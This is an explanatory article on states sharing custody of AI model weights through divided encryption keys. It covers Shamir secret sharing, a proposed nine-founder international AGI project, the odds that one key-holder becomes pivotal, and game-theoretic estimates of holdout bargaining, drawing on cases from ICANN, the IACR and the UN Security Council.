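# Holdout bargaining by the pivotal key-holder when several states share custody of AI model weights

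## How states could share control of an AI model's weights

When several states share custody of an AI model's weights, each holds part of the means of unlocking the model, so none can run it alone. Writers on AI governance have proposed this arrangement for international projects to build very advanced AI. No state is known to have tried it.

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Anyone who has the weights file and enough computers can run the model without asking its developer. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. A weights file costs a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the cost of the most expensive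 training run would rise from half a billion dollars in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. States that cannot afford this alone have a reason to pool their money, and they must then agree on who keeps the file.

### Why a state would want part of the key

A state that relies on a model kept in another country risks having that country withdraw it. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues warned that a state with frontier AI could threaten to degrade or cut off service to states that depend on it. Seven months later, the United States briefly cut off foreign users.

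On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic disclosed the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disputed that such a narrow finding justified recalling the model. Because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, three days after releasing them.

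Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found the method, and that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks it in over 99% of cases. It also reports that the government let a set of US organisations back on to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the interval ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

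The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but the way it came about alarmed other governments. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Washington published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies, and that the French president warned against building on models that might become unavailable overnight. They compare the case with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

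Partners in a joint project fear instead that the host state will seize the model. The data centres have to be in some state's territory, and that state can take them over whatever treaty it has signed.

Dividing the key protects against this kind of seizure better than it protects against a cut-off, because holding part of a key only gives a state the power to refuse. A host that storms the data centre while the weights are locked gets a file it cannot read. A partner that has lost access can withhold its part to deny the host access too, which may help it in a negotiation but does not restore its own access. To run the model again, it needs the cooperation of enough other key-holders, a copy of the file outside the host's reach and the computers to run it on. These conclusions follow from how the mechanism works; the June case did not test them, because no foreign government held part of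 any key.

### Dividing the key

The project encrypts the weights, scrambling them with a key (a long random number), and then divides the key rather than the weights. The standard method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 article *How to share a secret*. It splits the key into n pieces, called key shares. Any m shares are enough to recover the key, and fewer than m reveal nothing about it. This rule is called an m-of-n quorum, and a state that holds one share is a key-holder.

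The case of 2-of-3 needs only a straight line. Let the key be 7, and let there be three key-holders, A, B and C. The program that divides the key picks another number at random, say 4, and uses it as the slope of a line:

y = 7 + 4x

The line meets the vertical axis at 7, the secret. A receives the point (1, 11) on the line, B receives (2, 15), and C receives (3, 19). The program then deletes the line and the key.

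If A and C cooperate, they can calculate that y rises by 8 from A's point to C's while x rises by 2, so the slope is 4. Going back one step in x from A's point then gives the key, 11 − 4 = 7. Any other pair gets the same answer. B alone has only one point, and many lines pass through it. The key could be 3 with a slope of 6, or 9 with a slope of 3. With ordinary whole numbers, B would still learn that the key is odd. Shamir's method prevents this by doing the arithmetic in a number system that wraps round at a large prime, like the hours on a clock, so every possible key fits B's point equally well.

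For a larger quorum the line becomes a curve with more bends:

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹

Here S is the key and the other coefficients are random. Any m points on this curve determine it, just as two points determine a line, so they also determine its value at x = 0, which is S.

Two features of the scheme matter for bargaining. First, the shares are interchangeable, so no state's share is worth more than another's until it is known who else is contributing. Second, the shares unlock nothing unless there are enough to meet the quorum, so if the quorum is six, five shares are no more useful than none. A key-holder is called pivotal if the others cannot reach the quorum without its share.

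### From request to unlocked model

No project has published an operating procedure, but the proposals imply one. After training, the project encrypts the weights in its secure facility, splits the key into shares, sends one to each key-holder and deletes the original key. Later, a requester, perhaps a member state or the project's own staff, tells the key-holders which model it wants unlocked and for what purpose. Each key-holder either sends its share or refuses, which it can do by not replying. Once m shares have arrived, a computer rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights.

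How much control the key-holders keep depends largely on which computer unlocks the weights. If it is an ordinary machine, its operator can read and copy them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the copy problem: whoever receives information also gains control over its use. A key-holder then has only one real chance to refuse, because the requester can keep a copy after the first unlocking and need never ask again.

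The alternative is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The key-holders put their shares into the enclave, which rebuilds the key inside, runs the model, releases only the answers and then wipes the key. Every new session can require a new round of consent, which protects the key-holders far better but also lets them hold out repeatedly.

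Some software decrypts without ever rebuilding the key. Each holder performs part of the decryption with its own share, and the program combines the parts. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes working code that does this for medical statistics. The code needs a contribution from every party (n-of-n), so any one of them can block decryption. It also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. A party that returns a malformed part can spoil the result without triggering an error, so a state using a similar scheme for AI weights might refuse while appearing to agree.

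### The "Intelsat for AGI" design

The most concrete plan that includes a divided key is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note dated 26 January 2026 from the research group Forethought. Forethought's website lists it among the articles of the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites.

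The plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. Members buy equity and vote in proportion to it. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, 10% is reserved for all countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. Most questions are decided by simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

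The founders' half of that rule would also apply to unlocking the weights. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that only two-thirds of the founders together could unlock them. A footnote suggests Shamir's method or something similar. The stated purpose is to guard against US defection, for example if the United States took full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Half of those data centres would be on US soil, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might not accept the switches.

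The two-thirds requirement means that six of the nine founders must agree. Each founder counts equally, so the United States counts no more than New Zealand, and any four can block by withholding their key shares. The United States cannot unlock the weights alone or keep them locked by withholding its own key share. It can still keep them locked through the vote, because everyone else's equity adds up to 48%.

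The United States would also have little margin in reaching a two-thirds vote. It needs another 14⅔ percentage points, and the other eight founders have 15 between them. If those eight hold equal stakes, all of them have to vote yes unless later members make up the difference. A state's vote could therefore be necessary even if its share of the key is not. This assumes that all the equity carries votes. Companies may buy some of it without getting votes, which would widen the margin.

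The draft treaty in the note's appendix sets a looser rule for major decisions than the main text does. It requires two-thirds of the vote share but omits the separate condition about founders. A project that adopted the treaty's wording and still built the 6-of-9 lock could lawfully pass a decision and then be unable to open the file.

MacAskill would probably not be surprised by such a gap, since he expects to be wrong about many of the specifics. He calls the note work in progress on a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he is only tentatively in favour of an international project at all. The note is useful as a reference design because its numbers let readers work out who can block whom.

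The voting rules come from Intelsat. Under its first agreements, in 1964, the United States held 60.1% of the votes and needed another 12.5% for important decisions, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently. MacAskill's plan for AGI has no such provision. A treaty could lower Intelsat's threshold after a deadline because it was only a rule for counting votes, but a 6-of-9 key still requires six shares after any deadline unless somebody builds the exception into the system.

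### Other proposals, and what exists

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a paper from DeepMind, suggested sharing control of a model by giving each party a different portion of its parameters. It measured how much retraining an outsider would need to fill in a missing portion, using image recognition, Atari games and a simulated 3D environment. This was harder for models trained by trial and error than for models trained on labelled examples, and the difficulty depended more on which parameters were missing than on how many. Unlike a missing key share, a withheld portion can be rebuilt by the other parties at some cost, and that cost limits what the party withholding it can demand.

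Bluemke and colleagues discuss joint control for groups that have pooled data, computing power or researchers, and liken it to a deposit box with several locks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which a model can be trained or used only if all parties agree. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a US-led partnership of allied states and companies to carry out the largest training runs. The proposal most similar to the Forethought lock is probably "model locking", from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Chips encrypt the weights during training, and a central or multilateral body issues the decryption keys. In more advanced versions, several parties must jointly authorise a release.

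Engineers have so far built shared control only on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The institute wanted to test a model without revealing its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the weights private. The questions and weights went into a secure enclave that ran only code both sides had approved, and the test took under two hours. Either side could refuse any computation, so this was a working 2-of-2 veto, but the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were also public. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved and that the largest models will need significant engineering work. The Future of Life Institute reports a similar demonstration, in which a model's owner leases it to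 a borrower inside an enclave and keeps an off-switch. It says the result is not necessarily deployable as it stands.

An enclave shared among states would also have to withstand attack by the state that hosts it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists successful attacks on Intel's enclaves and notes that enclaves on AI chips could not yet protect a model running across many chips, as the largest models must. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years.

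Ansari also assesses a system, similar to the divided key, that requires several governments to sign before a training run can start. Ansari rates it "speculative", the lowest of four ratings, and no prototype exists. One open question is what the system should do when a signatory does not respond.

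## When a key-holder becomes pivotal

Whether one silent key-holder matters depends on how many others are ready to send their shares. The number of ready holders beyond those the quorum requires is the slack:

slack = n − u − m

The slack is n − m − u, where n is the number of key-holders, m is the quorum, and u is the number of holders who are absent, opposed or unable to act. In the Forethought design, six of nine founders must agree, so the slack is 3 if everyone is willing. If one founder refuses, the requester can simply ask another. If three founders drop out, the slack is zero and each of the remaining six is pivotal, because the requester needs them all. If a fourth drops out, the slack is −1 and power passes to the four missing founders, since any one of them could complete the quorum if still able to act.

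The pivotal key-holder need not be the last to answer. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, call a voter pivotal if the result is undecided before it votes and decided afterward. By that test, every vote has a pivotal voter. If all nine founders are willing and answer one after another, the sixth yes decides the result. Yet the sixth founder has no leverage, because the requester could have asked the seventh instead.

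Bargaining power depends on a stricter test, the one behind the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voting power. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines a voter as decisive if it could have changed the outcome by voting differently while everyone else voted as they did. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) points out that, in terms of sequences, this means looking only at those in which the voter comes last. The "last share-holder" is therefore a figure of speech, because at zero slack the founder asked first is as indispensable as the one asked sixth. But a founder gives up its power over that unlocking once it has sent its share, so it has a reason to answer late.

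Holders can also block as a group if together they have more shares than the slack. If everyone else is willing, that takes n − m + 1 holders, or four in a 6-of-9 lock. It takes fewer when other shares are unavailable. If one founder has lost its share and another has no functioning government that week, the slack is down to 1 and two allies can block. In Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the designer sets m and n according to how large a majority should be able to act and how large a minority should be able to stop it, because a veto for every member "can paralyze the activities of the group".

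ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, faced the prospect of zero slack in April 2020. It normally holds a ceremony every three months to produce the signatures that let computers check that domain-name records are genuine. At its Virginia site, at least three of seven outside representatives must attend, and they live in different parts of the world. After the pandemic closed borders, Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, reported that some attendees had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or company restrictions, and that others' flights had been cancelled.

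ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) include a fallback that would have used only the three representatives living in the United States. That would have made u equal to 4 and the slack 7 − 4 − 3 = 0. The minutes say this option had "no safety margin for non-attendance", and only two of the three could come on the planned date. Without a ceremony, domain-name lookups would have started to fail around the world in July. ICANN's account gives no sign that any representative tried to profit from this. The ceremony went ahead in California with seven people in the room, after the representatives had given what they held to ICANN staff.

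### How likely one holder is to be pivotal

Before a request goes out, nobody knows what the slack will be. Suppose that each of the other n − 1 holders is willing and able with probability p, independently of the rest. A given holder is pivotal if exactly m − 1 of the others are willing, which leaves the quorum one share short without it. The chance of this is:

P(pivotal) = C(n−1, m−1) × p^(m−1) × (1−p)^(n−m)

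The first term counts the ways of choosing which m − 1 of the others are the willing ones. In a 6-of-9 lock there are 56 ways to choose five willing founders out of eight. With p = 0.9, each has a probability of 0.9⁵ × 0.1³, or about 0.0006, and together they come to 3.3%. The same calculation for other quorums gives:

| Quorum | Smallest group that can always block | Chance a given holder is pivotal, p = 0.9 | Chance a given holder is pivotal, p = 0.7 |
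|---|---|---|---|
| 9-of-9 | 1 | 43% | 6% |
| 8-of-9 | 2 | 38% | 20% |
| 7-of-9 | 3 | 15% | 30% |
| 6-of-9 | 4 | 3.3% | 25% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 0.5% | 14% |

At p = 0.9, moving from unanimity to 8-of-9 hardly reduces a given founder's chance of being pivotal, because one refusal among the other eight states is almost as likely as none. Moving to 7-of-9 and then 6-of-9 reduces it much more. Under the 6-of-9 lock, a given founder is pivotal in only 3.3% of requests, but that figure depends heavily on the founders' goodwill. If each is willing only 70% of the time, it rises to a quarter.

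A low probability of being pivotal can also mean that the request is very likely to fail. Under 9-of-9 with p = 0.7, a holder is seldom pivotal because another holder has usually refused already. All nine agree only 4% of the time.

The assumption that states decide independently is the weakest part of this calculation. ICANN had spread its representatives around the world to reduce risk, but one pandemic kept many of them at home at once. Allied governments may also refuse together, for example after a safety scare or in a quarrel with Washington. Suppose that in the 6-of-9 lock, three of the other eight founders always act as a bloc, which is willing 90% of the time, and the remaining five decide independently as before. The chance that a given founder outside the bloc is pivotal doubles to 6.6%. The bloc itself is pivotal in 47% of requests, because its three members are only one short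 of the four needed to block a request, and a single refusal among the other six founders gives them the decision.

A more pessimistic assumption comes from Straffin's 1977 work, which *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) applies to the EU. It assumes that all voters share the same probability of saying yes, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The number of willing founders among the other eight is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 8. Only one of those nine numbers makes the remaining founder pivotal, so the chance of being pivotal is one in nine, or 11%, whatever the quorum. Lowering m from 9 to 5 therefore makes an unlocking more likely to succeed but doesn't make a given founder less likely to be pivotal.

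That is surely too pessimistic for a project whose members joined because they wanted the model. Still, 3.3% is probably too low for a group of close allies. Correlated decisions could also remove the problem, since if the other eight founders always made the same choice, the ninth founder's share could never decide the outcome in a 6-of-9 lock.

### Lost, opposed or bargaining

A key-holder that has lost its share cannot contribute, whatever it is offered. Another may still have its share but refuse because it considers the model dangerous or the purpose unlawful, and shared custody exists to allow such refusals. A third may have no objection but hold back because it expects to be paid. All three cases look the same to the requester, who receives no share.

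In 2025, one key-holder accidentally blocked the result of an election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a learned society for cryptographers. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), the IACR had elected board members every year since 2010 with Helios, an online system that keeps individual votes encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the key for the 2025 election, and Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result. The IACR announced on 21 November 2025 that one trustee had irretrievably lost a private key, "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", so nobody could read the result. The association voided the election, replaced a trustee who had resigned, and began a new vote the same day that ran until 20 December.

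The IACR pointed members to a public page where they could check the problem for themselves. The page showed that two trustees had uploaded their material and one had not, but not why. It would have looked the same if the third trustee still had the key and was refusing to use it, so members had to rely on the committee for the explanation.

The IACR also said it would move to a 2-of-3 threshold. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing a key, the chance of an unreadable election falls from about 3% to about 0.03%. But the new threshold also lets two trustees collude to read individual votes, which the old rule prevented. The association could ask its members to vote again, but an AI project that lost four of nine shares would have to retrain the model unless it had kept another usable copy or a way to recover the key.

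A project could identify lost shares early by making each state prove at intervals that it still has a working one. Telling a principled refusal from a bargaining one is harder. In theory, a state worried about safety should respond to better test results or tighter limits on use, while a state that is bargaining should respond to money, chips or concessions on another issue. In practice, a government that wants computing power has every reason to present its demand as a safety concern, and one with a real safety concern may ask for computing power to run its own tests.

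This uncertainty makes it hard to count the slack. Suppose six founders have agreed and three are silent. If all three have lost their shares or object on principle, the slack is zero and each of the six can hold out. If one of the three is only waiting for an offer, the requester can bargain with a seventh founder, so none of the six is indispensable. The six may not know which situation they are in, and a founder that wrongly believes itself pivotal could delay an unlocking that nobody else opposes.

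### One unlocking or many

A key-holder loses its leverage over a model once the weights can be used without its key. Unlocking them on an ordinary computer therefore gives each key-holder only one chance to be pivotal. A secure enclave can require the key-holders' approval repeatedly, giving each more than one chance.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted outside the enclave. The enclave must prove what software it is running before a separate key service lets it decrypt them. For especially risky models, the operator can keep the key service offline and connect it only when someone needs the weights. If a group of states controlled that connection, each use could require their consent again.

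New sites and software updates would have a similar effect. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a system that releases the key to a machine only after checking that machine's hardware and software, so a new data centre would need its own release. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* adds that changing the drivers, the operating system's core or the program that serves the model alters the measurements the release depends on. Somebody must approve the new measurements before the system releases the key again. In NVIDIA's system this is routine work within one organisation. If six governments had to give that approval, a driver update could give one of them a veto over a model already in use.

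A key-holder's chance of being pivotal at least once grows with the number of requests. With p = 0.9, a founder in a 6-of-9 lock has a 3.3% chance of being pivotal in any one request, but a 33% chance of being pivotal at least once over twelve requests a year, and 83% over a year of weekly requests. These figures treat requests as independent, which overstates the cumulative chances because a state willing in March is usually still willing in April. The value of a veto also depends on the request. A veto over a driver update is worth less than a veto over the first release, unless the old driver has a security hole or the model cannot run without the new one.

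A project can reduce the number of requests by making each approval last longer. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that a 2020 ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that ICANN would not need to hold another that year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), the official record, lists signatures for the last two quarters of 2020 and the first of 2021. ICANN itself kept the extra signatures and released them on schedule. For AI weights, a nine-month approval would give states fewer chances to hold out, but also fewer chances to stop a model that had turned out to be dangerous.

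### Votes and keys

Frequent unlocking would matter a good deal in the Forethought design, because the United States would have a majority of the votes but only one key share. Forethought's draft treaty lists the major decisions that need more than that majority. The list does not include further training of an existing model, moving it to another data centre, or restarting it after a fault, so these seem to be ordinary decisions that the United States could approve over everyone else's objections.

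If the weights are locked at the time, the United States also needs key shares from five of the eight other founders, so any four of them can stall the decision by doing nothing. If the eight hold equal stakes, four of them together have 7.5% of the votes, so a proposal could have more than 90% of the votes and still fail because the weights stay locked. If three of the eight are unavailable, any one of the remaining five can block the proposal with less than 2% of the votes.

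MacAskill does not specify which operations would require unlocking the weights again, and the size of the gap depends on this. If the weights stay decrypted inside an enclave for months, the United States can keep making ordinary decisions about a running model without asking for anyone's share. If every restart erases the key, the United States needs shares from five partners for routine maintenance.

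The mismatch could also let founders bypass the vote. Six founders could rebuild the key without the United States, although they would have only 11.25% of the votes. The treaty would forbid this, but the encryption would not prevent it if they had the encrypted weights and the computers to run the model.

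## How much a pivotal key-holder can extract

A key-holder that nobody can replace can ask for payment for its share. To see how much it might get, suppose that unlocking the weights is worth V to the requester and that the key-holders lose nothing by consenting. Whatever a key-holder receives is then rent, a gain beyond what it loses by consenting. Governments are as likely to pay in chips, access to the model or a concession on another issue as in money, but the calculations give all of these a monetary value.

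### One holder left

Suppose five founders have sent their shares to a 6-of-9 lock and only one other founder is available. Opening the lock is worth V, and it can't be opened without that last founder's share. The standard tool is Nash bargaining, in which each side gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. Neither side has anything without a deal, so the last founder gets V/2 and the other five together get V/2. If opening the lock is worth $10 billion, the last founder can expect $5 billion.

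An even split assumes equal bargaining strength, but one side may be better able to wait. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a prize until one accepts. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of the requester's eventual share by 10%, and the holder's by only 1%. This could happen if the requester is racing a rival and the holder has little use for the model.

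Let x be the fraction of V the holder gets when it makes the proposal, and y the fraction the requester gets when it makes the proposal. The holder offers the requester just enough to stop it waiting for its own turn, which is 0.9y. By the same reasoning, the requester offers the holder 0.99x. That gives two equations:

x = 1 − 0.9y

y = 1 − 0.99x

The solution is x = 0.917, so a holder that proposes first gets about 92% of V. Going first adds little, since the holder still gets 91% if the requester opens. The holder's share depends almost entirely on how patient each side is. If the holder loses 10% a round and the requester 1%, a holder that proposes first gets only 9%. Rubinstein proved that when each side loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage, a first proposer that loses less per round than the other side takes everything.

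Players in this model know each other's costs exactly and can foresee how the bargaining would go, so they settle in the first round. Governments know much less, and a greedy demand carries a risk that the model leaves out. In a different model by the economist Rasmusen, the side with the bigger share loses more if talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough, and the two sides end up with equal shares. The 92% is probably best read as a warning to requesters in a hurry, with an equal split as the more natural starting point.

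### Dividing V among all the holders

Before anyone has consented, a key share is worth less, because its holder may turn out not to be needed. The Shapley value measures what the share is worth at that stage. In the calculation, the requester and the n holders join a coalition one at a time in random order. The coalition can unlock the weights once it includes the requester and m holders, and whoever completes it gets credit for all of V. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

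The requester gets the credit if at least m holders joined before it. The number of holders ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n, which makes n + 1 possibilities, and n − m + 1 of those are m or more. The holders share the rest equally:

requester's value = V × (n − m + 1) / (n + 1)

each holder's value = V × m / (n(n + 1))

In a 6-of-9 lock the requester gets 4/10 of V, and the nine founders divide the other 60%, or 6.7% each. The founders' portion grows as some of them drop out:

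| Founders still willing | Requester | Each willing founder | All willing founders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40% | 6.7% | 60% |
| 8 | 33% | 8.3% | 67% |
| 7 | 25% | 10.7% | 75% |
| 6 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 86% |

When only six founders are left, the game is 6-of-6. The requester and the six founders are then equally indispensable, so they all have the same value. If five of the founders then consent, only the requester and the last founder are left to bargain. Setting n and m to 1 gives each of them half, as in the two-party case.

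In the Forethought design, the requester would often be the United States, which needs five shares besides its own. The formula therefore gives it 44% and each of its eight partners 6.9%. If three partners dropped out, the United States and each of the remaining five would get 16.7%.

Another way to divide V is to use the core, which game theorists define as the set of divisions that no group could improve on for its own members by cutting the others out. Suppose all nine founders are willing and one of them is due to receive $1 million. The requester could drop that founder, unlock the weights with six of the other eight and share the million with them. The requester could do the same to any founder that receives anything, so the core gives the requester all of V and the founders nothing. This is true whenever there is slack, that is, whenever n exceeds m.

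With exactly six willing founders, the core includes every possible division, from the requester keeping everything to the founders taking it all. This is because no smaller group can unlock anything, so no group can object to any division.

The two methods give different results because they treat spare holders differently. The Shapley value credits the founder that completes the quorum even if three others could have done so. In the core, the requester can get the founders to undercut one another until the price of a share falls to zero. If nine founders decide independently and the requester can easily approach them all, the core seems the better forecast, because the requester won't pay for a share that another state will supply free. The Shapley value is more useful when states are still negotiating the treaty and don't know which of them will be willing to supply a share years later.

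Collusion would weaken the core's prediction, because four allied founders can keep a 6-of-9 lock closed. If the four bargain as one and get half of V, each receives 12.5% of V, nearly twice its Shapley value. The other five still get nothing, because the requester needs only two of them.

### Why it pays to settle last

The Shapley value averages over every order, but in a real negotiation the order affects who gets what. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) models a developer who must buy every plot on a site and negotiates with one owner at a time, with all sales final. When a single plot on its own is worth as much to the developer as to its owner, the last owner gets half of the total gain, and each earlier owner gets half as much as the next one.

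Key shares fit this case because a single share is worth nothing to the requester or to its holder. At zero slack in a 6-of-9 lock, the sixth founder to settle gets V/2. The fifth knows that the requester will keep only V/2 after paying the sixth, so the fifth and the requester bargain over that amount and the fifth gets V/4. By the same reasoning, the founders receive, from last to first, 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.3%, 3.1% and 1.6% of V. The requester also keeps only 1.6%, so it may not bother to ask. The last founder to settle gets 32 times as much as the first, so each has a strong reason to wait for the others to settle, even if the delay harms everyone somewhat.

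The size of the gap depends on when the requester pays. In the same paper, Miceli and Segerson let the developer cancel its earlier purchases if a later one fails, and the advantage of being last disappears. If the sixth founder refuses under such a deal, the requester owes the other five nothing, so the requester and the sixth founder have only V minus those five payments to bargain over. The six founders and the requester then each get one seventh of V, which is also their Shapley value for a 6-of-6 lock.

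Bargaining with everyone at once does not necessarily help the requester. *Multi-person Bargaining With Complementarity* (Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2008) models a buyer who makes offers to all the remaining sellers together and receives counteroffers from them. If the project is worth nothing with two pieces missing and less than half its full value with one missing, the buyer cannot count on any gain when all the parties are very patient. A key that needs six shares meets both conditions, because fewer than six shares are worthless.

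A pivotal founder can extract more once the requester has spent money it can't recover. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Holdups and Holdouts*, trace the last seller's power to the buyer's earlier, unrecoverable commitments. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and will be worth $10 billion. A single pivotal founder that bargained before training could expect half of the $4 billion net gain, or $2 billion. After training, the $6 billion is gone whether or not the founder agrees, so they bargain over the full $10 billion and the founder gets $5 billion. The requester keeps the other $5 billion, $1 billion less than it spent on training.

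Their paper also discusses *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, a 1970 New York case in which neighbours asked a court to close a cement plant because of its dust and noise. Closing it would have meant losing 300 jobs and more than $45 million in assets, while the estimated harm to the neighbours was $185,000. The court refused to close the plant and awarded damages instead. If the neighbours had won the power to close it, they could have bargained for a payment based on the plant's value to its owner, which had little to do with the harm they suffered.

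### What limits the demand

A pivotal founder that wants the model unlocked can extract less. If unlocking is worth V to the requester and b to the founder, an even split of the joint gain requires the requester to pay the founder (V − b)/2, which falls to zero when b equals V.

Equity alone would do little to raise b to that level. If the eight smaller founders in the Forethought design hold equal stakes, each owns just under 1.9% of the project, against 52% for the United States. If an unlocking is worth $10 billion and the gains are divided in proportion to equity, the United States gains $5.2 billion and the pivotal partner $0.19 billion, so the partner could still ask for $2.5 billion. A partner whose hospitals and ministries depended on the model would lose more from a refusal than its equity share of the gains.

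The founder may get less if an older model, a commercial rival's service or a fresh training run could supply part of what the locked weights would. If the requester can earn A from an older model while the talks go on, an even split of the remaining gain gives the founder (V − A)/2. With V at $10 billion and A at $4 billion, that is $3 billion instead of $5 billion. An alternative that the requester can take up only by abandoning the talks has less effect. It only caps the founder's share at V − A, so a $4 billion alternative doesn't help a requester that already expects $5 billion from a deal. Retraining is an alternative of this kind. If it would cost $3 billion, including the cost of waiting, no founder can get more than that.

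The last founder's position could be weaker still if fewer shares unlocked something useful. For example, five shares might unlock a smaller model and six the full one. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta show that if the buyer can get more than half the full value with one piece missing, there is an outcome in which it keeps the entire gain, because it can credibly stop without the last piece. They prove only that this outcome is possible, and others may be too.

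Finally, the requester has to believe the founder's threat to refuse. A founder that loses nothing by consenting forgoes the payment when it turns down an offer, so if the requester could make one final offer and walk away, the founder ought to accept a token sum. Few requesters could do that convincingly, since they would still want the weights afterwards. A founder can strengthen its position by making it embarrassing to back down, for instance by having its parliament publicly set conditions for consent. If it expects many more requests, it may also refuse a good offer now to get better ones later. But its partners can punish it in trade or defence, and a small ally that depends on the requester for its security may not dare to ask for anything like V/2.

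### What governments receive for Security Council votes

Economists have tried to measure what governments get for their votes in the United Nations Security Council. The council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten elected members that serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. If all five permanent members vote yes, any four elected members are enough, so a single elected member is rarely pivotal. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, cite a 1996 calculation by Barry O'Neill that used Shapley's method and gave each permanent member 19.6% of the voting power and each elected member less than 0.2%. On that basis, an elected member's vote should be worth very little.

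Kuziemko and Werker tested this with US aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They compared each country's aid during its time on the UN Security Council with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional changes in aid. US aid rose by 59% while a country was a member, though the increase was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8%, which could easily be due to chance. The average member received an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN.

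The increase depended on how much the council mattered that year, measured by the number of *New York Times* articles about it. In quiet years, members received essentially no extra aid from the United States. In the busiest third of years, their US aid rose by nearly 170%, or about $45 million. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and cannot know whether a war will break out during their term, so this comparison is more convincing than the overall average. The timing also fits, since aid rose in the year a country won its seat and fell back to about its old level after the country left.

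The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The calculation behind the 170% counts a year without aid as a year with $1 of aid, so a country that goes from nothing to a modest grant shows an enormous percentage increase. When Kuziemko and Werker left out the years without aid, the busy-year increase fell to about 40%. In the same check, members received about 41% less than usual in quiet years, which vote buying does not obviously explain.

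For *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) collected every member's vote on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. US aid rose by about 42% for elected members that voted with the United States every time in a given year. Members that disagreed even once got no detectable increase. Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) followed the same pattern, rising by 51% for members that always agreed. World Bank loans to those members also rose by 51%, but the difference between them and the dissenters could be due to chance. The results held after allowing for how closely each country voted with the United States in the General Assembly, so general friendliness probably does not explain them.

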